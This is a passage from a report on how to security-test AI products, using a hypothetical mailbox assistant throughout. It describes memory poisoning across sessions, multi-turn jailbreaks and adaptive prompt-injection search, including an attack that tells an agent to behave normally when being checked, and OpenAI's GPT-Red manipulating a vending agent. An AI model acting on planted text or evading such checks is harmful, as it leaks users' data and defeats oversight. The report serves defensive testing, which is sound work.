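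Suppose the company has an office in Warsaw. A tester who knows only English can use software to translate the planted emails into Polish. But a literal translation may not sound like something a Polish manager would write, and a model may respond differently to unnatural phrasing. The tester would also struggle to judge whether the assistant's Polish summary warned the employee about the email or concealed what the assistant had done.

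## What do tests that send a single request miss?

Web testers mostly alter and resend single requests, which misses some flaws. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment that contains a script, and the site replies with its usual thank-you message. The script runs later, when an administrator opens the page of comments. To check whether logging out ends a session, a tester has to log out and then resend an earlier request. To find out whether a customer can cancel a purchase but keep the loyalty points, a tester has to go through the whole sequence.

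Web testers can find stored scripts by putting a unique string in each form field, then browsing the rest of the site to see where each one appears. This works because ordinary software usually stores text unchanged. But an AI product may shorten the text, reword it or merge it with something else, and the stored version may affect only certain later requests.

### Where an AI product keeps state

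State is whatever a program keeps from one request to the next. A language model keeps none in ordinary use, so the software around it puts earlier text back into the context window. The mailbox assistant might do this in six ways.

| State | How an earlier input can affect a later action |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | An employee persuades the assistant that pay bands are not salaries, then asks for a colleague's pay band. |
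| Automatic summary of a long conversation | The summary keeps a request to copy in an outside address but leaves out that it came from an email. |
| Long-term memory | The assistant saves a false preference from an email and applies it in next week's session. |
| Retrieved documents | A contractor edits the shared price list in March, and a question in June brings up the edited passage. |
| Files | The assistant copies a planted instruction into its notes and reads the notes before its next task. |
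| Messages between agents | An agent that reads mail passes a stranger's request to one that books meetings, which treats it as a colleague's. |

Text can get into memory without anyone asking the assistant to remember it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four routes: an explicit command to save something, a system prompt instruction to save useful facts, automatic summaries, and software that turns past experience into procedures for later use. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily do better at long tasks but also give attackers more openings. Restricting memory to reduce this risk therefore makes the product worse at those tasks.

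### One email, three sessions

Suppose the mailbox assistant has a long-term memory and a folder for its own notes.

1. On Monday, the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, mentions that the employee always has outgoing invoices copied to a certain outside address. The assistant writes an accurate summary and saves the supposed preference to memory.
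2. On Wednesday, the employee asks for a checklist for sending invoices. The assistant consults its memory, includes the copy among ten other steps and saves the checklist. The employee skims it and deletes the supplier's email.
3. On Friday, the employee asks the assistant to send a customer an invoice. The assistant follows the checklist, and the outside address gets a copy.

On Monday the assistant read mail and saved a preference, both of which it is allowed to do, and nothing left the company. Wednesday's request involved no outside text. On Friday the employee asked the assistant to send an invoice, and a guardrail that examined the context window would have found only the employee's words and the company's own checklist. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which an email leads an agent to forward every future invoice.

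A tester who sent Monday's email and then checked the mail log would record the attack as failed, and a tester who tried Friday's request on a clean account would see an ordinary invoice.

### How often does stored text come back?

A memory attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, the software retrieves it in a later conversation, and the assistant acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage separately on six models, using instructions hidden in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of the false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent.

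When the later request was related to the false memory, the software retrieved the memory in 94 to 98 per cent of tests, and the models acted on a retrieved memory in 60 to 89 per cent. When the request was unrelated, retrieval fell to 13 to 18 per cent, and the models acted on a retrieved memory in 6 to 17 per cent. A tester who plants a false preference about invoices and then asks about holiday dates will probably conclude that the attack failed.

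Across all three stages, the attacks on agents' actions succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of tests with related requests, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and the false memory appeared in 24 cases on each. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that the flaw exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

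Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compare these attacks to stored cross-site scripting. They tested five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance products, using memory, files and connected tools' stored data. The agents saved the attacker's text in 77 per cent of cases, and the full attack succeeded in 42 per cent. Planting a false fact worked in 74 per cent of cases, changing an action in 36 per cent and changing a preference in only 7 per cent. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, by contrast, attacks on preferences and other conversational behaviour succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of cases with related requests. The two groups used different memory software and different goals, so neither set of figures can safely be applied to another product.

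Yang and colleagues followed planted text for longer. They joined AgentDojo's tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions, with a fresh context window for each session. They planted one text in a tool's output, usually in the first session, and checked every later session for its effects. They repeated this with five memory systems and with a version of the text that a model had tuned for each system.

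With a system called Graphiti, the tuned text made the agent misbehave immediately in 4.3 per cent of runs and in at least one later session in 30.1 per cent. With another, Mem0, the figures were 9.7 and 39.8 per cent. A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of these failures. The later rates are higher partly because each run has several later sessions in which to fail, and because the researchers tuned the text for its later effects. Before tuning, the attack's immediate success rate was higher than its success rate per later task in all five systems.

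### Do longer conversations help the attacker?

An attacker who talks to the product directly can also spread an attack over several messages in one conversation. In a method called Crescendo, the attacker asks for slightly more in each message.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of the danger. Experienced testers had up to 30 minutes each to jailbreak a small Llama 3 model protected by one of four defences. The 240 harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92 per cent of the successful conversations took more than one turn. But the experiment changed both the attacker, from machine to person, and the format, from single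 prompt to conversation, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two success rates.

Multi-turn attacks can succeed without a skilled human running them. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a defence that had cut the success of single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8 per cent in earlier research. An automated version of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, got past it in 54.2 per cent of attempts, although the model used to judge success did not always match the researchers' own judgements.

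Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has published two larger comparisons. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also held 499 conversations, mostly of five to ten turns, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The attacks' average success rate was 13.1 per cent for single prompts and 64.2 per cent for conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 1,456 conversations in all. The table shows some results from both.

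| Model | Cisco study | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 2025 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 2026 | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 2026 | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 2026 | 64.9% | 30.9% |

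Amazon's Nova Micro did better in conversations than against single prompts, as did the two other Nova models in the test. A buyer who ranked models by single-prompt results would therefore get the wrong order for conversations. The multi-turn figures from the 2025 and 2026 studies are not comparable because the 2025 study counted successful conversations, while the 2026 study counted attacks, about five per conversation.

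Extra attempts may account for much of the gap in the 2025 study. An attacker with a 13.1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, even if the conversation itself gave no advantage. The single prompts also came from a separate collection, so the two tests may not have asked for the same things. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or a larger budget.

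*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same requests as single prompts and as conversations. Single prompts worked 21.0 per cent of the time and conversations 24.1 per cent, but the formats differed more in which attacks worked. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 per cent worked only as conversations and 8.3 per cent only as single prompts. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, but a third of those that worked as single prompts failed as conversations. The evidence and the models are old, but these results give a better reason to run both kinds of test than the large gaps in success rates do, because each kind finds failures that the other misses. A fair comparison would give the single-prompt attacker as many attempts as the conversational attacker has turns.

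These studies mostly asked whether a model without tools or filters would write something harmful. With an agent, an attacker can also divide a harmful job into steps that each look reasonable. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 644 cases in 28 simulated settings. In one kind of attack, a user requests a series of ordinary tool calls that together produce a harmful result, without ever asking for that result. In another, a shopper tells an agent to buy the cheapest product, and product descriptions gradually push the agent towards a particular brand. Defences designed for a single exchange often failed against these attacks.

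Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's testers chained several steps to attack a real product. The testers first used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. They then planted text that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

### Designing a test that spans sessions

To test for the invoice attack, a tester needs to know what the assistant's memory, notes and document index contain before Monday's email arrives. An empty account is easy to reproduce, but the results can be misleading. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a memory system called Letta retrieved planted text in 56 per cent of later sessions when its memory started empty. When its memory started with about 50 ordinary conversations, it did so in only 8 per cent, and the attack never affected a later task. With another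 system, Memora, the attack still got through at least once in 45 per cent of runs with a full memory. A tester should therefore try both an empty account and one that resembles an employee's after several months of use.

Resets require more care than in a single-request test. Even if the tester restores the mailbox and opens a new session before each run, the runs aren't independent if the assistant's memory survives, because run 12 may succeed thanks to something the assistant saved in run 3. If the reset clears the memory too, the test cannot detect the invoice attack. Xie and colleagues began each case with a new simulated environment, sent the attack, ended the session and deleted the conversation, but kept the files and memory for a second session with a harmless request. A tester can then repeat the case, clearing one store at a time to find which one carried the instruction.

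Deleting the original false memory may not fully reset the agent. Yang and colleagues found that agents wrote new memories containing the same instruction. If the tester can't inspect or restore everything, using a new account for each run is safer.

The tester also needs several accounts at once. One sends the planted email and a second receives it. A third gets the same email without the planted text, to show whether the assistant would have copied the invoice anyway. A fourth belongs to a colleague who shares a folder with the recipient but received neither email. If that colleague's assistant starts copying invoices too, the planted email has affected more than one employee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a shared memory, or one summariser serving many agents, can spread an attack this way.

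The order of events can also matter. An employee who has already told the assistant where to send invoices may be harder to fool than one who has not, so the tester should try planting the email both before and after that instruction. When Yang and colleagues planted their text halfway through a sequence instead of at the beginning, it was generally less effective but still worked.

Some memory software processes a conversation only after it has ended, so an immediate check may come too early. The tester can repeat the invoice request after one, ten and thirty sessions. Yang and colleagues ran longer sequences and found that the attack faded with four of the memory systems. With Letta, starting from an empty memory, it still worked about 15 per cent of the time after more than 30 sessions.

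Searching the memory for the planted sentence is a poor substitute for these checks. The software may have reworded it, though a distinctive outside address is likely to survive. Finding the text also doesn't prove that it will affect the agent. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent.

### Choosing among the paths

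If an attacker can choose among *b* kinds of message at each of *n* turns, the number of possible conversations is:

$$b^n$$

If each turn can use any of ten kinds of message, there are 100 possible two-turn conversations and a million six-turn ones. Running each six-turn conversation 50 times would take 50 million runs. Sessions add more possibilities, since even five events, such as receiving an email and saving a checklist, can happen in 120 orders.

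Testers have fewer conversations to try if they work backwards from a harmful consequence, as ASPIRE does and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise. For the invoice attack, the tester would list what could change the recipients of outgoing mail, ask how a stranger's text could reach each item, and skip any conversation that can't lead to an outgoing message.

Testing the stages separately saves more work. Suppose a stranger can plant text in eight places, the assistant has five stores, and the tester wants to try ten later requests. Testing every complete sequence would take 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 cases. Testing whether text from each place reaches each store takes 40, and putting a false entry directly into each store and trying the ten requests takes 50, for a total of 90. Pulipaka and colleagues also separated the stages, partly because Sonnet 4.6 saved too few false memories to give useful results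 for the later stages. But an entry the tester writes by hand may be more persuasive than anything an attacker could get the assistant to save, so the most promising combinations still need a complete run from the original email to the outgoing invoice.

The tester has to decide how many turns to allow in a conversation. *SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply, so a three-turn limit could miss many failures. Longer conversations cost more, especially when people write them. *M2S* (2025) studies ways to condense a multi-turn jailbreak into one prompt, which is cheaper to repeat. The condensed prompt may preserve an argument built up over several messages, but it can't show whether a false memory persists for days.

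Automated attackers can cut the number of conversations by continuing only from the most promising replies. With ten kinds of message and six turns, an attacker that keeps the best two conversations after each turn sends 10 + (5 × 20) = 110 messages. Such a search would probably discard the invoice attack at the first step, because Monday's reply was an accurate summary. To keep that attack in the search, the tester has to score changes to the assistant's memory and files as well as its replies.

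## Why does academic research on attacking models fit product testing poorly?

Adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on learned models and defences against them, is more than 20 years old and has produced thousands of papers. But many of the attacks in those papers need access that no outsider has to a product like the mailbox assistant, and few resemble what criminals do.

### A computed change to a photograph

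In the field's classic attack, a researcher takes a photo that a model correctly labels as a cat and changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The model then labels it as something else. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example.

To a computer, a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. For each number, the attacker wants to know whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the model's error, and by how much. The full set of answers is called the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues described a simple way to use it in 2014, which is to move every number a tiny amount in whichever direction increases the error:

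$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the photo, *y* the correct label, *L* the model's error and *ε* the size of the change. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction. Each change is too small to see, but the effects accumulate. If each change raised the score for a wrong label by 0.0001 and the effects added up, all 150,000 would raise it by 15.

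A computer can find the whole gradient in one pass backwards through the model's calculations, but only if it has the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. An attacker without the weights could change one number in the input at a time and watch the score, but this would take about 150,000 queries for a single step. Researchers call an attack with full access to the model "white-box" and one without it "black-box".

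Text makes the calculation harder, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by 1 per cent but can't change a word by 1 per cent. GCG, the best-known gradient method for language models, uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then tries them. Producing a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable".

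### Laboratory conditions

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the usual standard in this research, which counts a model as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test items correctly. This standard makes defences easy to compare, but the conditions of a product test are different in almost every respect.

| | Typical research attack | Test of the mailbox assistant |
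|---|---|---|
| Target | One model | A hosted model with filters, a mailbox, a document search and a mail server |
| Access | The model's weights | What an employee or a stranger can see, unless the owner provides more |
| Permitted change | Too small for a person to notice | Any email that might reach the inbox |
| Attempts | As many as the computer can run | Limited by cost, by the service's rules and by people who notice |
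| Result | A score on a benchmark | Whether a contract left the company |

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 63 per cent of the papers experimented on images and only 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20 per cent tested a real system, and 27 per cent did not mention costs. They did not fault the individual papers, since a researcher can reasonably study one model in isolation, but a field made up mostly of such studies provides little evidence about the security of finished products.

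Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, also describe how Facebook blocks spam. An attacker who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual activity. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack. The first layer would probably block anyone who tried to send the classifier 256,000 trial images. A blocked attacker also can't tell which layer was responsible, so they don't know what to change.

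### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues examined the records of a commercial phishing detector to see what real attackers do. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages, partly by their logos. In July 2022 it received hundreds of thousands of inputs and flagged 9,174 pages as too uncertain to classify automatically. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples.

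The tricks were crude. Attackers had altered the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped it in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. Some pages used more than one trick. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. The changes are also easy to see, but a phisher needs only a page that a hurried victim will accept.

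Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. Their method would also tend to miss the attacks they were looking for. A well-computed adversarial example would make the detector confident that a fake page was safe, so the page wouldn't be among the uncertain cases they examined. They also picked out candidates by eye, so they could have missed changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nobody uses computed attacks.

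They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intrusions. An outside attacker can't see such a system's gradients, usually can't query it, and can't freely adjust one feature of network traffic without affecting others.

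Research papers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it takes, but Apruzzese and colleagues show that this can mislead. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, the last day. One person finished on day 12 but came third for using 608 queries. The winners had waited to see how others did, so their finish date doesn't show how long they worked. But an attacker who pays a few cents per query would surely prefer the faster method.

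### What practitioners told researchers

Apruzzese and colleagues recount that Kumar and colleagues surveyed people who build or protect machine-learning products at 28 companies in 2020, and found that most didn't know how to respond to attacks on models. They worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures to attacks on models, and the general response was "Why do so?"

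A company might give that answer because it has weighed the risk or because it has never thought about it. Other surveys suggest the second reason was common. In one from 2021, many developers admitted they had never considered securing their models. But Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, had considered adversarial examples and gave them low priority because criminals already had many other ways past his company's detectors.

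These answers all date from before products built on language models became common. In 2020 a company's model might have sorted images behind several other systems, where a stranger could hardly reach it. The mailbox assistant reads whatever a stranger sends, so its developer can't dismiss attacks on the model as an academic concern.

Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 AI products, report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They also observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than computed suffixes. In one test, they attacked a product's internal functions and stole private user data by combining several handwritten injections with knowledge of how the product's parts fitted together. Testing only the model or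 only the surrounding software would have missed this attack.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Academic researchers have also had trouble testing their own defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted, and got around seven of them. Several of these defences had stopped the standard attacks only by making the gradient hard to compute, and an attacker who changed the method could still fool the model.

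Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same problem in defences for language models. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, and had usually tested with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack tool. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to how the defence behaves. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

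The attackers were gradient methods, models trained by reinforcement learning, automated search and people. The automated search included prompt injections on agents.

1. The program keeps a pool of candidate attack texts.
2. A language model reads some earlier attempts, with their results, and writes improved versions.
3. The program plants each new version in the agent's data and runs the agent.
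4. A second language model scores the result from 1 to 10, so that the search can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
5. The program keeps the best texts of several different kinds and repeats the process, up to 800 times.

The table shows some of the results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
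|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are filters.

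The problem with fixed attacks is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini columns. With no added defence, the model resisted the template in every scenario, so a developer using only the template could have reported a perfect score. But the search succeeded in three-quarters of the same scenarios, typically after about 58 queries.

Two of the defences, PIGuard and Spotlighting, cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini to about half, although Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would raise it again. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

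The attack on MELON was adapted to the way that defence works. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. When the researchers gave the search program a description of how MELON worked, it wrote attacks that instructed the agent to behave normally if its task was to summarise. This raised the attacks' success rate on a Llama model from 76 to 95 per cent.

These experiments favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take, so they gave the attacker ample computing time and often access to a filter's confidence score. They also left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside text, because the attacks would have failed in most scenarios.

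#### People against the search program

More than 500 people took part in an online contest against some of the same defences. Of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

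Individual results from the contest are hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 29 per cent of attempts succeeded without the Spotlighting defence and 44 per cent with it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. People with different skills may have entered the two challenges, and Nasr and colleagues warn that some entrants submitted the same thing repeatedly.

Programs that needed little computing power had long attacked image classifiers more effectively than any human could. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language model has more in common with ordinary computer security, where experts use tools but devise most new attacks themselves.

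### Why vendors distrust fixed attack sets

Vendors now make the same criticism of their own tests. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning, in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". A developer can train a model on published attacks until it resists all of them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in *GPT-Red* (2026) that models quickly learn the patterns in a small collection of attacks but remain vulnerable to anything else.

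Wallace and colleagues reran the attacks that people had written for the IPI Arena contest on OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, and none worked. They then had an automated attacker write new attacks for the same kind of scenario, and a few succeeded (fewer than 4 per cent). A tester who ran only the old attacks might have concluded that the problem was solved.

Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can create a weakness. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that after it trained early versions of Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, the models became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A test that used only tool results would have shown an improvement.

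A fixed set of attacks is still useful for a quick check after each change to a product, because it takes little effort to run and gives comparable results. Any old attack that works on the mailbox assistant reveals a problem, but if they all fail, the developer has learned only that the assistant resists known attacks.

### Where computed attacks still matter

If the mailbox assistant ran on an open-weight model, an attacker could compute gradients on their own identical copy, with no query limit or monitoring. The filter in front of the main model may be public even when the model itself is secret. Of the four filters Nasr and colleagues tested, all except Google's Model Armor were small classifiers with public weights. A tester should therefore ask which parts of a product an attacker could obtain and practise on.

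An attacker can also build or download a substitute for a model they can't reach, compute an attack on the substitute, and hope it works on the original. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) argues that substitutes make it matter much less whether an attacker has full access or none. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies this idea to malware detection. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, it considers an attacker who runs much the same search but picks changes at random. The gradient makes the search more efficient by showing which parts of a file are worth changing.

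Attacks transfer less reliably with language models. Wallace and colleagues say that attacks computed this way do not carry over easily to new models or settings. A tester with limited time should probably try handwritten attacks and automated rewording first, then add computed attacks if the product uses public weights.

Academic research has also found leaks that an ordinary penetration test would not look for. A language model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them when prompted. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites studies by Carlini and colleagues from 2021 and Nasr and colleagues from 2023 in which models revealed private information. If the company had trained the assistant's model further on its old emails, an employee might be able to extract a sentence from a director's message without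 opening the director's mailbox, and the mailbox's access checks would not prevent this.

### Attackers that vendors train

By late 2026, vendors were using methods from academic research to attack their own products. Google DeepMind (2025) built a system to attack Gemini continuously because finding flaws by hand was "slow and inefficient", and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its browser agent. Vendors' early attempts had disappointed them, with OpenAI saying in 2024 that automated attackers tended to either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work.

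OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the best documented of these attackers. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it against other models, which learned to defend themselves at the same time. Wallace and colleagues describe each round roughly as follows.

1. The software picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's email, and a harmful goal, such as sending out a password.
2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the one place where it may put text, for example the body of an email.
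3. It tries drafts on the defending model, sees what happens and revises them.
4. It submits a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach, it earns nothing.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

When the researchers used only one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks, but with several defenders it had to look for each one's particular weakness.

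These rules are much closer to product testing than those of the image experiments. GPT-Red needs no gradients from the model it attacks, and it tries to make an agent with tools take a harmful action. In one trial it attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that took orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false details to make a message look as if it came from an administrator.

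GPT-Red still has advantages over an outside attacker. OpenAI gave it a description of the vending machine system and a close copy to test attacks on. In training, it sometimes had access to everything the defender did after reading an attack, and often to the probabilities of the defender's tokens. Someone who emails the mailbox assistant usually can't see what it does in response.

OpenAI's post about the project, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives success rates against GPT-5.1 of 84 per cent for GPT-Red and 13 per cent for people in scenarios from the IPI Arena. These figures don't show that machines have overtaken people since the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, because Wallace and colleagues describe them as averages, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never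 consider.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from its own attacker, GPT-Red, and reports that the model fails against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-5.6 resisted about 50 to 89 per cent of attacks in harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. An attacker with a different style might find weaknesses that neither set of tests covers.

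Google has published less about its system. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google says in its 2026 report on Gemini 4 that it rewards its automated attacker for finding new ways to manipulate the model, not just new wordings. But Google doesn't list those methods in the report or say how many the tests covered, so outsiders can't compare the attacker's thoroughness with that of other tools.

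An outside firm hired to test the mailbox assistant can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal to stop criminals from getting it. But the firm can copy part of the method. In experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without practice, and considerably better when it could try drafts on the target and revise them. To get the same benefit, a tester needs a private copy of the assistant, with its filters and tools in place, and permission to attack it thousands of times.

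## What remains to be tested if the model is assumed to be manipulable?

A testing firm that has neither a private copy of the mailbox assistant nor time for thousands of attempts can assume that an attack on the model has already worked and test what the attacker could do next.

Microsoft's red team plans on the assumption that the model can be manipulated. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume it "will produce arbitrary output", and that a model given private information will output that too. They support this assumption partly with the theoretical result that if a model has any chance of generating a particular output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

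The result does not show how hard that prompt is to find or whether it would fit in an email. In some tests, the strongest models now resist almost every planted instruction. The assumption that the model can be manipulated is too pessimistic as a prediction about any one email, but it is still useful for planning because an attacker can keep trying. Willison says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a guardrail that catches 95 per cent of attacks would get "a failing grade" in web application security.

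Conventional testers do something similar in an "assumed breach" exercise. The owner gives them an ordinary employee's account or laptop, as if a phishing email had already succeeded, and they find out how far an intruder could get from there. This saves them days of trying to get in, and the owner learns about the internal defences. In a test of an AI product, the tester starts with control of the model's output instead. A real attacker would keep that control only while the planted text remained in the context window, unless the assistant had also saved it to memory.

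### Choosing the model's outputs

The test has four steps.

1. List everyone who can put text in front of the model. For the mailbox assistant, that means the employee, colleagues who edit shared documents and anyone who can send an email.
2. List every tool, every source of data and every way out of the product. The ways out include the mail tool, saved files, links in an answer and images that the employee's browser loads.
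3. Treat each of the model's outputs as if the attacker had written it.
4. Check what the surrounding software does with each output, and whether the people on the first list should be able to cause that.

For the third step, the tester can replace the model with a stub, a small program that returns outputs the tester has written in advance. The test mailbox, document search, mail server and web page stay as they are. One output might be a call to the mail tool to send the dummy contract as an attachment to an outside address. The software handles this call as it would if a planted email had caused the real model to make it.

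A stub makes much of the test repeatable again. A planted email that seldom fools the real model may need hundreds of attempts to work, but a single run with the stub shows whether the software would send the contract, and the developer can repeat that run exactly. An outside tester needs the owner's help to use a stub, because the traffic between a product and its model does not usually pass through the user's browser.

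| Output the tester supplies | What the software should do | Result that would be a finding |
|---|---|---|
| A call that mails the dummy contract to an outside address | Show the employee the address and attachment, and wait for approval | The contract leaves without approval |
| A search for a salary file | Apply the employee's access rights | The search returns a file the employee cannot open |
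| A request for another employee's mailbox | Refuse | Messages come back |
| An answer that includes an image from an outside site | Remove the image | The browser contacts the site |
| A new preference to copy invoices to an outside address | Ask the employee, or record where the preference came from | The assistant saves it as the employee's own |

How serious a result is depends on who can cause it. An employee who tricks the assistant into emailing out a contract gains nothing, because they could have attached it themselves, but a stranger who does the same gains the use of the employee's access. David C passes on the standard that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. By that standard, the assistant should lose access to document search as soon as it opens a stranger's email.

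Some attacks on AI products do not involve manipulating the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's testers sent a malicious video file to an AI video-processing service. An outdated component then made requests on the testers' behalf and returned details of the service's internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by measuring the lengths of the tokens in network traffic. A tester who listed only the model's tools would have missed this leak.

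### EchoLeak, stage by stage

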